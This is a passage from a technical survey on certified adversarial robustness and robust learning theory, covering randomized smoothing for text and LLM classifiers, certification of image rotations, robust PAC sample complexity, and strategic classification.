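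A computer can't count every possible vote, so it estimates the share of votes for each label from a random sample. If 900 of 1,000 random versions get the label "spam", the true share is at least 0.88 with 95% confidence, which is still enough to certify the prediction against four changes. The certificate therefore also holds with 95% confidence.

### CluCERT and large language models

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to language models. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The system then replaces random words with synonyms, groups the resulting versions by meaning, and keeps only the largest group. The target model labels the versions in that group, and the system uses the vote to calculate how many word changes the answer should tolerate.

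The table shows the average number of tolerated changes, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the target. RanMASK hides words without filling the gaps, and SelfDenoise has a language model fill them.

| Method | Film reviews | News articles | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

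These numbers are small, since an attacker who may swap any word in a review can make far more than one or two changes. They also count edits to the shortened text, and an attacker's edit could change which words the model keeps when it shortens the original.

The filter assumes that versions with the right meaning resemble one another, while faulty ones are scattered among the smaller groups. This assumption can fail when most of a word's listed synonyms belong to the wrong sense, because the largest group may then contain the faulty versions. Chiang and Lee found this to be common with WordNet, CluCERT's main source of synonyms.

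The proof also assumes that f receives the same text whenever g keeps none of the changed words. That is true if g leaves blanks, but CluCERT replaces each removed word with a synonym. The synonyms chosen for "film" and "movie" can differ, so f may receive different texts.

The other gap concerns γ, a factor by which CluCERT multiplies Δ. γ is how often the answer changes when g keeps a changed word. Wang, Jin and colleagues approximate it by the leading label's share of the vote, which assumes that correct votes don't depend on which words the attacker picks. But an attacker would pick a word like "free", and versions that keep "free" are more likely than average to get the label "spam". In that case the approximation is too optimistic. For example, if the leading label has 80% of the votes and g keeps two words out of 20, the strict formula allows three changes and the approximation allows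 four. CluCERT's figures are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

Smoothing a language model also takes a lot of computation. CluCERT generates 1,000 versions of each input, although using a synonym list instead of a language model to fill the gaps made it about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that voting can't help a model that does badly on altered prompts, because the votes come from those same prompts. They avoid repeated queries by correcting the average shift that random typos and formatting changes cause in a model's outputs. Their certificates are useful for accidental variation in prompts, but they cover only random changes, not an attacker's search for the rare change that does the most damage.

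### Certifying every angle in a range

The grid attack by Engstrom and colleagues tries 31 angles, so it can miss an error at an angle between two of them. A certificate for rotation covers every angle in a range. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, built a fast version of a 2019 method called DeepG, with the aim of eventually checking systems that help aircraft find the runway. Given a network, an image and a range of angles, it works as follows:

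1. Split the range into short intervals, such as 60 intervals of one degree.
2. In each interval, compute every pixel's brightness at a few sample angles. Fit one straight line below these values and another above them.
3. Shift the lines outwards far enough to allow for angles between the samples.
4. Pass the lines through the network and check that the correct label wins everywhere in the interval.

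The image has a certificate if every interval passes.

Step 3 is needed because interpolation makes a pixel's brightness follow an uneven curve as the image turns, and the curve may dip below the lower line between two samples. Let r(θ) be the gap between the curve and the lower line at angle θ. If the gap can change by at most L per degree, then throughout a piece of width w

r(θ) ≥ r(midpoint) − L·w/2.

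Suppose the gap is 0.004 at the midpoint of a piece 0.1 degrees wide, and L is 0.2. The gap anywhere in the piece is then at least 0.004 − 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.006, so moving the line down by 0.006 makes it a valid lower bound for that piece. The method checks every piece this way and uses the largest shift needed.

Lines work better than boxes because the lines for all pixels depend on the same angle. A box lets each pixel take its worst value at a different angle, which no real rotation can do. On one network for CIFAR-10 photographs, an earlier method using boxes certified 23% of images, even when it split the range of angles into intervals of two millionths of a degree. The method using lines certified 65% with intervals of one degree.

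The table compares the old and new versions of DeepG on 100 images each. Both certified the same share.

| Images | Range | Interval | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | DeepG, time per image | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| Handwritten digits | ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48 s | 1.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |

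In the first row, every digit that the network classified correctly has a certificate. The second row shows that the missing certificates at 6° came from loose bounds, not from errors by the network. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens the bounds by using several line segments per pixel instead of one. With 6° intervals, this certified 91% of the digits but took 28 seconds per image, so splitting the range more finely now seems the better choice.

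Larger images remain difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 200 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network not specially trained for rotation.

The approach extends to other changes that a few numbers can describe. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) adapts DeepG to rotating, shearing, tapering and twisting 3D shapes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of camera position. Its method certified 61% of handwritten digits and 69% of CIFAR-10 photographs against rolling the camera by up to 5 degrees, but only 5% and 10% against tilting it up or down by the same amount. It certified none of the tested traffic signs against any camera movement, but 178 of the checks timed out, so this result doesn't show that every sign can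 fool the network.

Combinations of transformations are even harder to certify, because the number of pieces multiplies. Cohen and colleagues certified shifts in two directions by splitting the range of shifts into 100 squares. Combining these with the 60 intervals for rotation would give 6,000 pieces per image. Engstrom and colleagues found that combining rotations and shifts was far more damaging than using either alone, so separate certificates for each don't cover the most damaging attacks.

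### Smoothing along the directions in which images vary

Voting can also certify changes to images. For rotation, g can turn the image by random angles drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If at least a share p of the votes goes to one label, the answer holds for any rotation smaller than

σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 10° and p = 0.9, this is 12.8°. The formula assumes that turning an image twice gives the same result as turning it once by the total angle. Interpolation breaks this assumption on a pixel grid, so a real certificate has to allow for the difference.

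*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* applies the same formula without specifying a transformation. For each image x, the method finds the 500 most similar training images and calculates the directions in which they differ most. It then adds random noise along those directions, in proportion to the variation in each. If these images have variance λ along a direction, the certified region extends σ·Φ⁻¹(p)·√λ from x in that direction.

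The team tested this on a network that judges whether a person in a photograph is smiling. At σ = 1, certified accuracy on 100 faces was 86%, compared with 45% for ordinary noise, which made the classifier answer "no smile" every time. The 41-point gap overstates the advantage, because the same σ doesn't mean equally large changes under the two methods. However, the team's tests with noise of equal size suggest that the choice of directions helps.

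This guarantee and one about listed transformations support different conclusions. With a certificate for rotations up to 10 degrees, an engineer knows exactly which images are safe. The fitted region may or may not include a 10-degree turn, and it generally excludes a change to a single pixel, because it covers at most 500 directions. It may also include images whose true label has changed. In the team's own pictures, the noise alters smiles and opens and closes mouths, although the network's task was to detect smiles.

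The proof also keeps the noise fixed to the neighbours of the original image x, but a deployed system receives only the altered image z. It would look up z's neighbours and add different noise, so its answer could differ from its answer on x even when z lies inside the certified region. For these reasons, the method seems more useful for studying natural variation than for stopping a relational adversary.

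### Chains longer than the certificate allows

A certificate for changes to two words doesn't cover an attacker who changes three, and a certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees doesn't cover one who can rotate the image again. Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word, but each word only once and only to a substitute for the original, because repeated swaps can change the meaning.

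They also calculated that, with unlimited chains of substitutions, 19,122 of their 50,000 words would end up in a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that treats all the words in this group alike can't use any of them to judge a review. Most of the other words (24,389) had no substitutes.

If every possible input had a certificate for single steps, no chain of steps of any length could change the prediction, by the argument behind Proposition 1. A certificate for one text doesn't guarantee this, because the attacker can move to a neighbouring text that has no certificate and continue from there. A useful classifier must leave some texts uncertified if a chain connects inputs that it labels differently.

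Some relations do allow a certificate for the full closure. If an attacker can only add API calls, the reachable set contains every binary list that keeps the original program's 1s and changes any number of its 0s to 1s, and a box describes this set exactly. If a linear detector gives no call a negative weight, adding calls can never lower a program's malware score, so every program it detects has a certificate against any number of additions. However, such a detector can't treat any call as evidence that a program is harmless.

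Every such proof covers only the transformations on the defender's list. Bouri and colleagues note that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonyms, which is often unrealistic. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight substitutes per word, chosen by the similarity of their vectors, and an attacker with a thesaurus may find others. A longer list covers more of these substitutes but also includes more false synonyms, and a certificate can then guarantee a wrong answer, as it did for the certified digit classifier.

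## How many examples robust learning needs

A certificate covers one input at a time, but a defender needs a classifier that withstands attacks on inputs it never trained on. Learning theorists ask how many training examples that takes.

### Ordinary learning

In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard framework, a learner receives m labelled examples drawn at random from a fixed but unknown source and outputs a classifier. The classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for example, the learner must have at least a 99% chance of outputting a classifier with an error of 5% or less.

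The number of examples needed depends on the class H of classifiers considered, such as all neural networks of a certain design. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of H is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Suppose each filter in H marks a message as spam if it has more than t exclamation marks, where t varies between filters. A message with five exclamation marks can get either label, depending on t. But no filter marks a message with three as spam and lets through one with seven, so the VC dimension is 1. If the filters could also have an upper limit, the VC dimension would be 2.

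If some classifier in H makes no errors, the best learner needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor, where d is the VC dimension. If none is perfect and the aim is to come within ε of the best one's error, the learner needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, again up to a constant factor. If d is infinite, no learner can succeed for every source.

### Why minimising robust training error can fail

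Robust PAC learning replaces the error with the robust error, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy. The obvious method is to pick the classifier in H with the lowest robust error on the training examples. This is adversarial training with an idealised attack that always finds the worst reachable input. Without an attacker, picking the classifier with the lowest training error works for every class of finite VC dimension.

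A learner is proper if its output always belongs to the hypothesis class H, and improper if it may output some other classifier. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed an H of VC dimension at most 1 for which every proper learner fails at robust learning, however many examples it has, even when H contains a perfectly robust classifier.

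A small version has six harmless emails, each with five rewordings that the attacker can reach. For each of the 15 pairs of emails, H contains one classifier that marks one rewording of each email in the pair as spam and everything else as harmless. No two classifiers mark the same rewording as spam.

The VC dimension of this class is 1. Two rewordings that belong to the same classifier always get the same label as each other, and two that belong to different classifiers are never both spam. Either way, H can't label them in all four possible ways.

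Now suppose that only four of the six emails ever occur, all equally often. The classifier that is weak on the other two is perfectly robust. A learner that has seen two of the four can rule out every classifier that is weak on either of them, which leaves six classifiers. All six have zero robust error on the training data, so the learner can't tell from the data which is best. On average, the classifier it chooses is weak on one of the four emails, which gives a robust error of 25%.

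The general version has 3m emails, of which 2m occur, and each classifier is weak on m emails. For any proper learner, there is a choice of the 2m emails for which its robust error after m examples is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The full proof combines infinitely many such classes into one, so no sample size is large enough for a proper learner.

An improper learner can solve the email problem by taking the majority vote of any three classifiers from H. At most one of the three marks any given rewording as spam, so the majority is always right, although no single classifier in H outputs "harmless" every time.

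### Closing the gap in sample size

Montasser and colleagues proved that a more elaborate vote works for every class of finite VC dimension d and any reachable sets. The number of examples in their bound grew with d·d*, where d*, the dual VC dimension, is the largest number of classifiers whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 10 that is 2,047, so the bound could be about 2,000 times the number needed for ordinary learning.

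Two papers closed this gap. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed the factor d* for the case where some classifier in H is perfectly robust. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same result and also obtained the best possible rate when no classifier in H is perfectly robust. In the worst case, robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the reachable sets.

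Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains a classifier on each possible subset of the training examples, minimising the robust training error each time, and takes a majority vote. In their proof for the perfectly robust case, they leave out each of the m examples in turn and count how often the vote trained on the rest fails. If it fails for q examples, they choose, for each such example i, a reachable version zᵢ that the vote gets wrong.

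1. At least half of the classifiers trained without example i are wrong at zᵢ. Half of all subsets omit example i, so at least a quarter of all the classifiers are wrong there.
2. By averaging, at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong on at least a fifth of the q versions.
3. When q is larger than d, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (2.72q/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs. One of the patterns with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from many different subsets.
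4. A classifier that is wrong at zᵢ can't have trained on example i, because training would have made it right on the whole reachable set. All the subsets behind the common pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other once q exceeds 60d. The vote therefore fails on at most 60d of the m left-out examples, and its expected robust error on a new example is at most about 60d/m. For a class with d = 1, about 6,000 examples reduce this bound to 1%. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the reachable sets, so it also holds for an attacker who can chain transformations without limit.

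The method as described needs 2^m training runs. Montasser's version trains on random samples of the data and needs a number of runs roughly proportional to d*. He also proves that, for some classes, a learner with fewer than d* runs can fail however many examples it has. Those classes therefore need exponentially many training runs instead of exponentially many examples. For linear classifiers, d* is about the same as d, so the method needs far fewer runs.

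Each run also assumes a perfect search of the reachable sets, and that search is PSPACE-hard in the general case. Wang and colleagues needed weeks for a single run on source code, even with a weakened attack. The runs for a vote can go in parallel, but dozens of them would still need far more computing power than that team used.

"No more examples" is also a claim about the worst data source for each kind of learning. On a particular source, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and others about two round clouds of points in n dimensions. Ordinary learning needs the same number of examples for any n, while robust learning needs a number that grows at least as fast as √n/log n. The guarantee also only compares the learner with the best classifier in H, whose robust accuracy may be poor if the relation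 connects many inputs with different labels.

### When a proper learner is enough

The email class is artificial, and it is unclear how often proper learning fails in practice. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, give a condition that rules the failure out. Each classifier in H has a set of inputs on which the attacker can change its answer. If the collection of these sets also has finite VC dimension, minimising the robust training error works. Linear classifiers with norm balls meet this condition, and Ashtiani and colleagues believe that most natural combinations of classifiers and attacks do. In the email construction, this VC dimension grows without limit as the number of emails increases.

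Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learning fails for any neural network design that people use. Their result is therefore a reason to try voting, but it doesn't show that adversarial training does poorly because it is a form of proper learning.

Making the attacker weaker doesn't always restore proper learning. Raman and colleagues use a criterion that tolerates a fixed share of harmful transformations, but some classes of VC dimension at most 1 still have no successful proper learner under it. A proper learner does succeed if the penalty rises gradually with the share of transformations that fool the classifier, instead of jumping at a threshold.

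### Transformations that form a group

Known symmetries can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Shao and colleagues study transformations that form a group, such as quarter turns of an image, and assume that these transformations never change an image's true label. They measure error on unaltered images, so their learner doesn't have to withstand an attacker.

They define two dimensions:

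- The *VC dimension across orbits* is the largest number of inputs, all from different orbits, that H can label in every possible way.
- The *VC dimension of orbits* is defined in the same way, but counts only classifiers that give the same answer throughout each of those orbits.

Suppose there are k upright images with n rotations each, and H can label all nk pictures in any way. The ordinary VC dimension is nk, but both orbit dimensions are k. With 1,000 images and four rotations, the ordinary dimension is 4,000 and the orbit dimensions are 1,000. The two orbit dimensions can also differ. If every classifier in H labels each upright image differently from its upside-down copy, the dimension across orbits can still be k, but the dimension of orbits is zero.

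Data augmentation, a common way to use a symmetry, adds every transformed copy of each training example to the training set. If some classifier in H is right on all the natural images and their copies, the number of examples augmentation needs depends on the dimension across orbits, which can be far smaller than the ordinary VC dimension. The best learner needs a number of examples that depends only on the dimension of orbits, which can be smaller still.

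Suppose there are 100 upright pictures, and the only transformation turns a picture upside down. Every classifier in H answers "no" on all upside-down pictures and "yes" on exactly 50 of the upright ones. The data consist of 50 upright pictures whose correct label is "no". After training on ten of them and their upside-down copies, a proper learner must choose a classifier that answers "yes" on 50 of the other 90 upright pictures. Since 40 of those 90 are in the data, the classifier mislabels about 22 of the 50 pictures in the data on average, an error of 44%.

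A better learner turns the new picture upside down. Every classifier in H labels the flipped copy "no", and the picture and its flipped copy must have the same label, so the learner can label the new picture "no" without any training. Augmentation doesn't allow this inference because it applies the symmetry only to training pictures.

Augmentation can even do harm if H contains a classifier that is right on the natural images but wrong on some copies. In an example from Shao and colleagues, the photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the transformation swaps the background. H contains only two classifiers, both based only on the background. One labels every bird on water a water bird and every bird on land a land bird, and the other does the reverse. A single original photograph is enough to identify the right one. But after augmentation every bird appears once on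 each background, so both classifiers are wrong on half of the training set, and a learner can't choose between them by training error. A learner that keeps track of which photographs are originals avoids the problem.

Against an attacker who can swap backgrounds, however, the classifier that ordinary training picks has zero robust accuracy despite its 100% clean accuracy, because one swap fools it on any photograph. Augmentation lowers clean accuracy here, but it can't lower robust accuracy, which was already zero.

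Normal forms let us use orbit dimensions for robust error too. Suppose the defender has an exact normalizer N for the orbits, and some classifier in H is perfectly robust. That classifier labels N(x) correctly, so an ordinary learner can train on the pairs (N(x), y). If the resulting classifier f has error ε on normal forms, then f(N(x)) has *robust* error ε.

Each normal form lies in a different orbit, so the relevant dimension is at most the dimension across orbits. For the k images with n rotations, the defender gets a robust classifier using only as many examples as it takes to learn k images, with one training run and no attack search. The combined classifier f(N(x)) may not belong to H, so normalize-and-predict is an improper learner. In the email example, every classifier in H labels the original emails correctly, so normalize-and-predict succeeds immediately if those emails are the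 normal forms. The argument requires an exact normal form, but the normalizer for source code gives only an approximate one.

### Learning from attacks alone

All these learners are given the reachable sets. For unknown reachable sets, Montasser and colleagues give a simple procedure for a learner that has only a perfect attack oracle. The procedure uses the oracle to attack the current classifier on each training example in turn. Whenever an attack succeeds, it adds the altered input with its correct label to the data and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack.

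The number of oracle calls depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time. The spam filters that count exclamation marks have 1,024 possible limits. A learner that always uses the middle of the remaining limits rules out at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes. With 1,000 training examples, the procedure needs at most 11 passes, or 11,000 oracle calls.

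If the limit can be any real number, as in a filter based on average word length, the VC dimension is still 1 but the Littlestone dimension is infinite. A learner that knows the reachable sets then needs few examples, while one with only an attack oracle has no guarantee, no matter how many times it calls the oracle.

The same dimension also caps the damage a real attacker can do. If one of the 1,024 limits withstands every attack, and the learner finds out the true label after each successful attack, the attacker can succeed at most ten times, even by changing methods over time.

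### Checking someone else's classifier

Ashtiani and colleagues consider the opposite situation, in which an auditor knows the reachable sets and wants to estimate a classifier's robust error, but can only query the classifier.

Suppose inputs are points in the plane and the classifier divides it with an unknown straight line. If each reachable set is a diamond (an L_1 ball), the auditor needs only five queries per input, one at the centre and one at each corner. If the line cuts the diamond, at least one corner is on the opposite side from the centre. About 1/ε² random inputs then give an estimate to within ε.

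If the reachable sets are discs, no fixed number of queries is enough, because the line can cut off a sliver between the queried points. A fixed number is enough if the auditor may also count failures slightly outside the disc. For a margin of 1% of the radius, the auditor can query the corners of a 23-sided polygon that encloses the disc and fits inside the larger circle.

This kind of audit depends on finding a few reachable inputs such that the classifier's answers on them reveal its answers on the rest. For the linear malware detector with no negative weights, checking the original program is enough if the attacker can only add API calls. But if a classifier might be wrong at a single arbitrary point among infinitely many, the auditor can't expect to find that point, even though the class of such classifiers has a VC dimension of only 1.

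Ashtiani and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, robust learning is possible with fewer examples when the attacker needs few queries. Their result assumes that the learner knows the reachable sets. Under the same assumption, the 2026 bounds hold regardless of how many queries the attacker needs.

### People who change their own features

The same question about sample size applies to strategic classification, which also uses manipulation graphs. The learner's goal there differs from robust accuracy, because people such as loan applicants change their features only if it gets them a better decision.

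*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that a class learnable without manipulation stays learnable if each person has at most k possible changes. When the bank knows the graph and sees each applicant's original features, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of about log k. Ignoring constants, 1,000 possible changes would multiply that number by only about ten.

What the bank sees matters more when applicants arrive one at a time and the bank updates its rule after each decision. If it sees only the altered applications, its regret (the mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule) can grow by a factor of k instead of log k. In batch learning, the factor stays at log k.

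Montasser removed a similar log k factor for adversaries with at most k reachable inputs. That result doesn't establish whether the factor can be removed here, because a robust classifier has to withstand every reachable change, while a bank only has to deal with the changes applicants choose to make.

If the bank doesn't know the graph but has a list of candidates that includes it, the bound grows by a term proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) handles this case by running a separate set of learners for each candidate. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, but running a million sets of learners would take a lot of computation.

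The true graph may not be on the list. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, define a measure of similarity between manipulation graphs and show that a small error in the graph only slightly affects the learner's performance. A bank can therefore work with an approximate graph.
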